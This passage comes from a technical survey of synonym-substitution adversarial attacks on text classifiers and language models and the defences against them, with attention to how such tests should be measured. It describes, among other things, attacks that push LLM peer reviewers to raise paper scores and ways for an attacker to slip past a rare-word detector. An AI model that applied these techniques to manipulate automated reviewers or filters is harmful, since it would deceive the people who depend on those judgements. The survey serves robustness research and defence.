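If only the answer is available, the tester can use a label-only attack or estimate the label's probability by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model answers "negative" in 17 of 20 runs, the estimated probability of that label is 85%, with a standard error of about eight percentage points, so detecting a small drop takes many queries.

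Repeated runs also show that a large language model can give different answers to the same text, which an ordinary classifier rarely does. Before attributing a changed answer to a synonym, a tester needs to know how often the same change occurs with the original text.

### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler to lower the confidence an LLM states in its answer, whether or not the answer changes. Their version uses this stated confidence in place of a label's probability, both to rank the words of a question and to choose the synonyms. It keeps the question above a minimum similarity to the original.

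They tested two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, on questions from three sets: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning). They attacked 200 questions from each set, using four kinds of prompt. Averaged over all 24 combinations, the results were as follows:

- Stated confidence fell by 5.8 percentage points.
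- It fell on 29.3% of questions, and by 18.5 points on average when it did.
- The model changed 22.2% of its correct answers and 34.9% of its wrong ones.

The average drop was 8.0 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.6 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama-3-8B changed about 31% of its correct answers and GPT-3.5-turbo about 13%. The type of prompt made an even bigger difference:

| What the prompt asks for | Drop in confidence (points) | Questions with a drop | Correct answers changed |
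|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 3.5 | 9.8% | 10.4% |
| Reasoning, then answer and confidence | 2.0 | 12.4% | 11.9% |
| Confidence for each step and overall | 11.7 | 52.6% | 27.9% |
| Several sampled answers, then their average | 5.9 | 42.5% | 38.5% |

The last prompt had the highest share of changed answers, but it is the only one whose answers are sampled at random. The attack searches for low readings, so it will find some by chance even if the synonyms have no effect. Submitting each question without substitutions, as many times as the attack queried the model, would show how much of the result is due to chance.

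The share of changed answers also depends on some very small sets of correct answers. When Llama-3-8B reasoned first on TruthfulQA, the published percentages of its correct answers that the four attacks changed are all multiples of one seventh. This suggests that it had originally answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly. The overall figure of 22.2% gives this setting the same weight as settings with many more correct answers.

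Answers often changed without a drop in confidence. With the simplest prompt, Llama-3-8B's confidence fell on only 7.0% of the TruthfulQA questions, but the model changed 15.9% of its correct answers and 18.9% of its wrong ones.

Attacking the instructions did more damage than attacking the question. For the first two prompts in the table, changing words in the question lowered confidence by about 2.8 points and changed about 11% of correct answers. Changing words in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, lowered confidence by 5.9 points and changed 21.8% of correct answers. Changing the worked example in the prompt lowered confidence by 4.5 points and changed 27.3%. An ordinary user usually can't edit the system prompt or the worked example, so these results are more useful for judging how carefully a developer should word a prompt than for judging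 what an outsider could do.

Obadinma and Zhu mention in their introduction that average confidence fell by up to 30%, but that drop came from adding strings of extra words to the prompt, not from substituting synonyms.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model's stated confidence gives an attacker little help in deciding which words matter. They removed words from each question in order of importance, asking the model again as they went. Answers changed more often as more words disappeared, but average confidence moved up and down without a clear pattern. It stayed within 15 points of its starting level even when most of the question was gone.

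### Attacks on automated peer review

The largest effects come from a study in which models reviewed scientific papers. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1 to write a review and give whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality, clarity and soundness. The attack tried to raise the total score, which could range from 8 to 80.

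A full paper has too many words to test one by one, so Lin and colleagues first had the model review the unaltered paper and looked for sequences of words that appeared in both the paper and the review. They changed words only in those passages, assuming that the model had attended most to them. The attack then followed TextFooler's usual procedure, with at most 50 words to change and 15 candidate replacements for each.

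They counted an attack as successful if the total rose by at least one point. These are TextFooler's results on a set of 523 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, between 2020 and 2023:

| Model | Success rate | Average rise in total score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 4.71 | 52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 91% | 3.94 | 58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 3.77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 2.98 | 58 |

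The reviews also became less critical. The average number of negative comments fell by between 0.37 for Mistral-Small-3.1 and 2.11 for Llama-3.3-70B.

The 92% success rate measures a much weaker effect than the similar rates in older results for BERT. A single extra point for clarity counts as a success, even if the recommendation doesn't change. GPT-4o's average rise of 4.71 points is about 0.6 points per aspect. Whether that would get a paper accepted depends on how close the paper was to the cut-off.

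Random variation may also explain a good part of the rise. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the output, and the attack kept the version with the highest score. If an unchanged paper's total varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 20 runs would be about 2.8 points above the average, which is nearly the whole rise for Llama-3.3-70B.

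Lin and colleagues rule out random variation because scores were significantly higher after the attack than before. But their statistical test would give the same result if the search had only selected scores that were high by chance.

The other attacks in the study make this explanation more plausible. For GPT-4o, inserting punctuation marks raised the total by 4.05 points, introducing misspellings by 4.41, and rewriting sentences in the style of the Bible by 4.73. Such different edits would be unlikely to have almost the same effect unless much of it came from something they share, such as the repeated scoring. The models could instead be sensitive to any edit. A tester could check by scoring the unchanged paper as many times as the attack does and taking the highest result, or by scoring the final altered paper several more times and taking the average.

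Some replacements still don't fit the context or change the meaning. In Lin and colleagues' example sentence, TextFooler changed "The model can also be used" to "The paragon can also be used". BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses a technical claim. Yet BERT-Attack's changed sentences averaged 0.98 for similarity to the originals.

### Larger and newer models

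There is little evidence on the effect of model size. Obadinma and Zhu also tested Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, but left out the adapted TextFooler because of the cost. The closest attack they ran on these models makes random synonym substitutions, but it also swaps neighbouring words and deletes others. It lowered Llama-3-70B's stated confidence by 4.7 points on average, compared with about 10 for Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o's confidence fell by 4.8 points and GPT-3.5-turbo's by about 5.1. Deleted words may account for some of the difference between the two Llama models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synonyms.

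In the peer-review study, GPT-4o's scores rose more than GPT-4o-mini's. These studies use different tasks and measures, and together they don't show whether larger models are more or less robust.

None of these models dates from 2026. *How Perturbations Propagate*, a 2026 study of robustness in large language models, measures how synonym replacement and other edits affect a model's loss and output. To find the most damaging edits, however, it shortlists for each position the 50 tokens that should increase the loss most, whether or not they are synonyms of the original.

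For every damaging replacement, it includes a control that puts a random token in the same position. Synonym tests could use a similar control, replacing the same word with a randomly chosen synonym, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of changing that word at all.

BERT's sharp drop in accuracy in 2019 and the smaller effects on GPT-3.5-turbo don't establish how vulnerable current frontier models are to these attacks. Anyone who needs to know about a particular model will have to test it on the actual task, with the prompt they intend to use.

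### When a drop in confidence matters

A drop in confidence that leaves the label unchanged has no immediate effect on a system that uses only the label. But many systems use the confidence score, and in those a drop can matter as much as a changed label.

Suppose a spam filter blocks an email if its probability of being spam is at least 0.95, and sends anything between 0.50 and 0.95 to a person. Replacing words with synonyms lowers one email's probability from 0.99 to 0.80. Its label is still "spam", but someone now has to read it. If a spammer does this to 500 emails and each takes a minute to check, that is more than eight hours of work. If the filter has no human reviewers and delivers everything below 0.95, the same drop puts the email in the inbox.

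For a system with a threshold τ, a tester should therefore count an attack as successful if

P_Y(X) ≥ τ  and  P_Y(X_adv) < τ,

where P_Y is the probability of the correct label. A higher threshold makes this easier. In the invented review from earlier, replacing "wastes" with "squanders" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.94 to 0.68. That fails as an attack on the label, but it succeeds against a system that acts only above 0.90.

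The share of texts that cross the threshold is more useful than the average drop in confidence, which can hide these crossings. Obadinma and Zhu report an average drop of 5.8 points, but confidence didn't change at all on most questions and fell by an average of 18.5 points on the rest. A drop of that size takes an answer from 90% to below 72%, enough for a service that sends answers with less than 80% confidence to a person to send this one.

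Having a person check an uncertain answer takes time but is usually safe. A wrong answer is worse when the model remains confident, because nobody checks it. Obadinma and Zhu found signs of this with AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered by attacks that were not designed to affect confidence. The altered film-review lines reduced the models' accuracy but lowered their stated confidence by at most 5%. A service that relied on stated confidence to catch mistakes would have missed many of them.

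Lower confidence can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. If synonyms lower the confidence to 70% but 90% of the answers are still correct, the model has become underconfident, which is the direction Obadinma and Zhu report. Anyone weighing the model's answers against other evidence would then give them too little weight, even though no label has changed. They would give them too much weight if the answers became wrong while the confidence stayed at 90%. A tester can distinguish these cases by recording the answer and the confidence for every text before and after the attack.

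## Making a model more robust and testing the gain

Defences against synonym-substitution attacks act at different stages. Training on altered texts is meant to remove the mistakes that the search would find. Synonym encoding gives a word and its synonyms the same code, so the attack's candidate replacements have no effect. Random substitution disturbs the probabilities that the attack uses to score words and choose replacements. Penalising a model's sensitivity during training reduces the effect of each replacement. A detector looks for altered texts after the attack has finished.

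### Training on altered texts

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the training texts, keeps their original labels and trains the model on both the original and altered versions. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler, and BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR. Morris and colleagues then tried it on the same dataset and found no significant change in robustness over five training runs with different random seeds.

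The rise from 11.5% to 18.7% is too large to be explained by the choice of test texts, since with 1,000 texts it is more than four times its standard error. But that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Jin and colleagues give a single figure, while Morris and colleagues averaged over several runs. Morris and colleagues found no gain from training on texts from either TextFooler or TFAdjusted, so the disagreement can't be due to TFAdjusted producing far fewer texts. Variation between runs seems the most likely explanation, though the training settings may also have differed.

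Later experiments are just as mixed. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences under the same attacks, with adversarial training among them. Two papers that propose other defences also used it as a baseline: Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, and Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*. These are some of their after-attack accuracies:

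| Experiment | Model and dataset | Attack | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | BERT, AG's News | TextFooler | 19.1% | 38.6% |
| Li and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | BERT-Attack | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 40.7% | 52.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Word-CNN, IMDB | PWWS | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Wang and Wang | Word-CNN, IMDB | PWWS | 13.5% | 10.5% |

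Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains are small because attacks are too slow to produce enough altered texts. They added only about one altered text for every ten originals, as did Wang and Wang. Making the altered texts in advance is also a problem because they exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have different ones.

Yoo and Qi's A2T addresses both problems. Its gradient-based ranking reduces computation enough to run the attack during training. The attack alters texts to fool the current version of the model, which then trains on them together with the originals. Yoo and Qi report that BERT and RoBERTa models trained this way were better at resisting both A2T and other word-substitution attacks, without losing accuracy on unaltered texts. Training with a fast attack can therefore help against attacks that need more computation.

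A developer can avoid searching for words altogether by altering the word vectors. Let X be the vectors of a text, Y its correct label, L the loss and δ a change to the vectors. Training then looks for model parameters θ that minimise the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, Y; θ)

The inner search takes several steps of length α in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If the total change becomes longer than ε, the search scales it back. The changed vectors usually don't correspond to real words, but the method needs no synonym list.

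FreeLB, a method of this type, normally limits the change to a very small ε. Li and colleagues removed this limit, which raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News from 30.5% to 45.8%. The change is still bounded, because t steps of length α can move the vectors at most tα. Their final version, FreeLB++, takes 30 steps on AG's News and 10 on IMDB. With many more steps, both clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered texts) and after-attack accuracy began to fall, perhaps because the changed vectors no longer resembled the original text.

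### Giving synonyms the same code

Wang and colleagues' Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) replaces words with codes before a text reaches the classifier. If "dull", "drab" and "bland" share the code "dull", the classifier receives "dull" for all three, so swapping one for another can't change its prediction.

To build the codes, SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. For each word without a code, it looks up the ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted vector space. If any of them already has a code, the word takes the code of the closest one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. SEM then gives that code to any neighbours that don't have one. The classifier trains on the translated texts, with no change to its architecture.

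SEM doesn't always give two synonyms the same code. Suppose "dull" is close to "drab", "drab" to "dreary" and "dreary" to "gloomy", with no other close pairs, and "dull" and "gloomy" are the two most common words. SEM starts with "dull" and gives its code to "drab". It then reaches "gloomy", which has no neighbour with a code, so "gloomy" becomes a second code, which SEM also gives to "dreary". An attacker who replaces "drab" with "dreary" still changes the classifier's input.

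Raising the distance limit would join the two groups, but it would also merge words with different meanings. On IMDB, after-attack accuracy was highest at the chosen distance of 0.5. Going through the words in random order made the defence much weaker.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, SEM raised BERT's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 40.7% to 89.3% on IMDB and from 68.0% to 88.5% on AG's News. Clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.5% on IMDB and from 94.6% to 94.1% on AG's News. But SEM and the attacks used synonyms from the same vectors, so the defence had largely merged the attackers' candidates in advance. SEM could do much worse against attacks that use candidates from another source.

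Merging words also discards distinctions that some tasks, such as textual entailment, need. If "kid" and "girl" shared a code, no classifier could tell that a kid running doesn't entail a girl running. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss hardly matters, because replacing 10% of the words in AG's News texts with arbitrary words lowered a network's accuracy by only 2.4%. But that test involved sorting news by topic, where many words point to the same answer, so it provides little evidence about entailment.

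### Random substitution and SAFER's certificate

Wang and Wang's method, RSE, replaces a share of the words in each training text with random synonyms, making a new selection on each pass through the data. It does the same to each text it classifies, which may overwrite the words an attacker chose. With RSE, a word-CNN's accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack rose from 13.5% to 81.2%, and its accuracy on unattacked texts stayed about the same (87.6% before and 87.8% after).

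A defence like this can give different answers to the same text, as a large language model can. An attacker could therefore do better by submitting each version several times and averaging the answers. A tester should also submit each final altered text several times.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random substitution to prove that some attacks can't succeed. It makes many random versions of a text by replacing each word with a random member of its perturbation set, a group of up to 100 related words. It then returns the label that the model gives most often. Let g(X, c) be the probability that the model gives label c to a random version of X. The proof, called a certificate, depends on how much an attacker can change g.

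If "drab" replaces "dull", the random versions come from the perturbation set of "drab" instead. When the two sets overlap heavily, the altered text produces mostly the same random versions as the original. For each word, SAFER therefore finds the smallest overlap between its set and the set of any listed synonym, as a share of the set. If the attacker may change at most R words, it takes the R smallest overlaps, q₁ to q_R, and computes

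q_X = 1 − (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R)

No permitted alteration can change g(X, c) by more than q_X. With Y as the correct label and B as the next most likely one, SAFER certifies the text if

g(X, Y) − g(X, B) − 2q_X > 0

The 2 is there because Y may lose as much as q_X while B gains as much.

For the earlier invented review, "A dull script wastes two gifted actors", suppose the model labels 90% of the random versions negative and 10% positive, a gap of 0.80. Suppose also that "A" and "two" have no listed synonyms and that each of the other five words has a smallest overlap of 0.9. If the attacker may change two words, at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the random versions are common to the original and altered texts. The model's answers could differ on the remaining 19%, so q_X is 0.19.

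| Words the attacker may change | q_X | 0.80 − 2q_X | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.420 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.258 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.112 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.410 | −0.019 | No |

With up to four changes, the vote stays negative whichever listed synonyms the attacker uses. The proof fails at five changes, but that doesn't mean a successful attack exists.

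SAFER has to estimate g from a sample, so Ye and colleagues draw 5,000 random versions of each text and accept a 1% risk of wrongly certifying it. With two labels, the margin must then exceed about 0.046 instead of 0, so the review would still pass with four changes.

The guarantee covers only the words on the list, because the calculation uses only their overlaps. If the list for "wastes" contains "squanders" but not "fritters away" or "misuses", the guarantee doesn't cover the last two. Ye and colleagues list words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in counter-fitted vector space, so TextFooler's lower minimum would allow many words that the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also covers any bad synonym on the list, such as "harmless" for "good".

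On IMDB, SAFER with BERT certified 87.35% of reviews as correctly classified even if the attacker changed every word to a listed synonym. Ordinary BERT scored 91% on the unaltered reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler. With a convolutional network, SAFER certified 81.16% of IMDB reviews, and an earlier method, interval bound propagation, certified 79.74%. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER certified only 24.92% with the same type of network, and interval bound propagation certified 14.00%. Interval bound propagation computes the range each number in the network can take when synonyms replace the words, and these ranges tend to become too wide to prove much.

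Larger perturbation sets overlap more, which helps the proof, but they also make the random versions differ more from the original text. With a convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Sets of up to 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and sets of up to 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

### Reducing the model's sensitivity

Other recent defences change how strongly the model reacts to its input. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train with a growth bound matrix, M. Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how fast output i can change as input number j changes. If a substitution changes the inputs by δ, then

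|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|

If two inputs have limits of 0.2 and 0.5 and change by 0.1 and 0.3, the output can move by at most (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.17. Adding the sum of M's entries to the training loss penalizes large limits.

With this training, a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, kept 76.8% accuracy on IMDB under the PWWS attack, compared with 0.2% under normal training. Its accuracy on clean text was 89.6%, slightly above the 89.1% under normal training. Each pass through the data was about 11 times as fast as with interval bound propagation.

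Bouri and Saoud describe their best IMDB result, 84.3%, as certified robust accuracy, but their results table gives the same figure as the accuracy under a particle-swarm attack. That figure counts texts on which one search failed, and another search might succeed on some of them. To certify a text, they would have to put the actual distances between each word and its synonyms into the inequality and check that the label couldn't change. For a BiLSTM, the proof would also have to follow the change through the rest of the text, because the matrix covers only a single reading step.

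Their BERT result looks even better, with 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++, but this 45-point lead can't be attributed to the defence alone. The FreeLB++ figure matches the one in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words, while Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings for their own model. The figures for SAFER also conflict, at 9.5% in their table and 39.5% in the benchmark.

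*S-GBT*, the 2026 successor, also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the model's sensitivity itself changes. It adds a term to the earlier limit:

|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|

Here T_ijk is an upper limit on a second derivative. The extra term can never be negative, so for the same M this bound is no tighter than the old one, although the paper describes it as tighter. Any benefit would have to come from training a smoother model.

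The reported accuracies seem to show a large benefit. A convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers reached 90.7% under the particle-swarm attack, compared with 67.3% for growth bound matrices. Yet its clean accuracy was only 63.3%, and an attack can't make a classifier more accurate. The explanation is that *S-GBT* counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The growth-bound figures appear to count all the sampled texts. Multiplying by clean accuracy puts them on roughly the same basis:

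| Model and dataset | Growth bound matrices | S-GBT as reported | S-GBT clean accuracy | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | 79.4% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 81.7% |
| CNN, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | 63.3% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | 66.4% | 59.6% |

On this basis, S-GBT does worse than the older method in all four cases, and the same conversion gives the same result for PWWS and the genetic attack. If the growth-bound figures count all texts, the reported gain of 23.4 points is actually a loss of about 10 points.

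PuRe, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) present in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, needs neither altered texts nor a penalty. It works on the vectors that the last layer of a model like BERT produces for the tokens of a text. It finds the direction in which these vectors are largest overall, their top principal component v, and removes it:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

If a text had two tokens with the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), the dominant direction v would be (1, 0), and removing it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). The idea is that an attack can exploit a dominant direction to push a text across the boundary between two labels. PuRe weights the tokens by their similarity before averaging the remaining vectors, and training proceeds as usual.

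According to the paper, PuRe improved robustness on most of eight datasets, with clean accuracy similar to that of other defences. Removing more than one component made clean accuracy fall sharply. For speed, PuRe uses a randomised method to find the component it removes, so a tester should repeat the attack with the exact calculation to rule out random variation as the obstacle to the attack's search.

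### Detecting altered texts

These attacks often replace a common word with a rarer one, as when PWWS changed "hilarious" to "uproarious". *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes et al., 2021) uses this pattern to detect attacks. The method replaces the rare words in an incoming text with more common words of similar meaning and classifies the text again. If the probability of the original prediction falls by more than a set amount, the method flags the text.

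In the earlier invented attack, the classifier gave "A drab script squanders two gifted actors" a 0.59 probability of being positive. Changing "drab" to "dull" and "squanders" to "wastes" would lower that to 0.06, and a drop of 0.53 would be a strong sign of an attack.

An honest reviewer may also write "drab", so the threshold has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Developers can set it by deciding what share of ordinary texts they are willing to flag. If a filter flags 10% of ordinary texts and one text in 1,000 comes from an attacker, false alarms will outnumber real detections by about 100 to one.

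An attacker who knows about the detector can discard any candidate much rarer than the original word. "Atomic" for "nuclear" and "films" for "film" might both go undetected. The detector would still make the attack harder by leaving fewer candidates, but a detection rate measured on ordinary PWWS texts doesn't show how much harder.

### A worked case of fair testing

Li and colleagues' benchmark gave every attack the same limits. An attack could try at most 50 candidates per word, had to keep a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.84, and could make at most 50 queries for each word in the text. It could change up to 30% of the words on AG's News and 10% on IMDB, whose texts are much longer. All the defences used BERT, and each attack ran on 1,000 test texts. These are some of the results, with RanMASK, a defence that randomly hides words and combines the predictions:

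| Defence | AG: clean | AG: TextFooler | AG: BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
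| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ did best against TextFooler on both datasets without losing clean accuracy, but TextFooler still changed about half of its correct predictions. On AG's News, RanMASK did better than FreeLB++ against BERT-Attack but lost almost three points of clean accuracy, so the best defense on that dataset depends on which attack is used. Small differences are unreliable because a result near 40% on 1,000 texts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On IMDB under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ and SAFER are too close to tell which is better.

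FreeLB++ is also Li and colleagues' own method. They chose its number of steps on held-out texts but say they mostly followed the original papers' settings for the other defences, which may have given FreeLB++ an advantage.

Li and colleagues didn't let the defences use the attackers' synonyms. The attacks used counter-fitted vectors, while defences that need a synonym list used one built from ordinary GloVe vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attackers', and for those words, the attackers' list contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave SAFER the attackers' list, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG's News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Two other defences that rely on synonym lists gained 11 and 16 points.

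SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB is 87.35%, but in the benchmark it kept 39.5% under TextFooler, even though the attack could change only a tenth of the words. Both results can be true because the certificate doesn't cover synonyms outside SAFER's list. The list may not explain the whole difference, though, because Li and colleagues averaged the model's raw scores over 16 random versions of each review, while the certificate is for a vote estimated from 5,000.

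The choice between averaging and voting mattered more than the list. On AG's News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, with the same clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the attack having less information. When nearly all the random versions get the same label, replacing one word doesn't change the vote, so TextFooler detects no drop in probability and leaves the word alone. An attack that doesn't rely on small drops in probability may fool the model just as easily.

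Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging when comparing defences. But if a deployed system will use voting, the tester should attack the voting system with a suitable method. One option is a label-only attack such as SSPAttack, which doesn't need a gradual fall in confidence. Another is to guide the attack with the averaged scores and submit its final texts to the vote. Testers should also choose a suitable attack for any other defence under which an ordinary attack suddenly stops making progress.

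Testing a defense also requires running the attack again on the defended model. Wang and colleagues found that, on AG's News, a word-CNN with adversarial training correctly classified 86.5% of the texts that PWWS had made to fool the undefended version. When PWWS attacked the defended model directly, its accuracy was 52.0%, so testing only on the old texts would have missed most of the remaining weakness.

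Defences tested with the same query budget can differ in how much compute they need. In the benchmark, SAFER and RanMASK classified 100 random versions of an AG's News text for every query, so each prediction takes far more compute than one from FreeLB++. A report on a defence should give the compute per prediction alongside the clean and after-attack accuracy, with both accuracies averaged over several training runs.

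None of these measures penalises a model for ignoring a real change in meaning. Some of TextFooler's texts do change the meaning, like the film review in which "riveting" became "baffling", and a defence gets credit for still calling that review positive. A tester can reduce this problem by scoring only texts that people have checked. The tester can also add some edits that should change the label, such as replacing "amazing" with "awful", and count how often the defended model's label changes.
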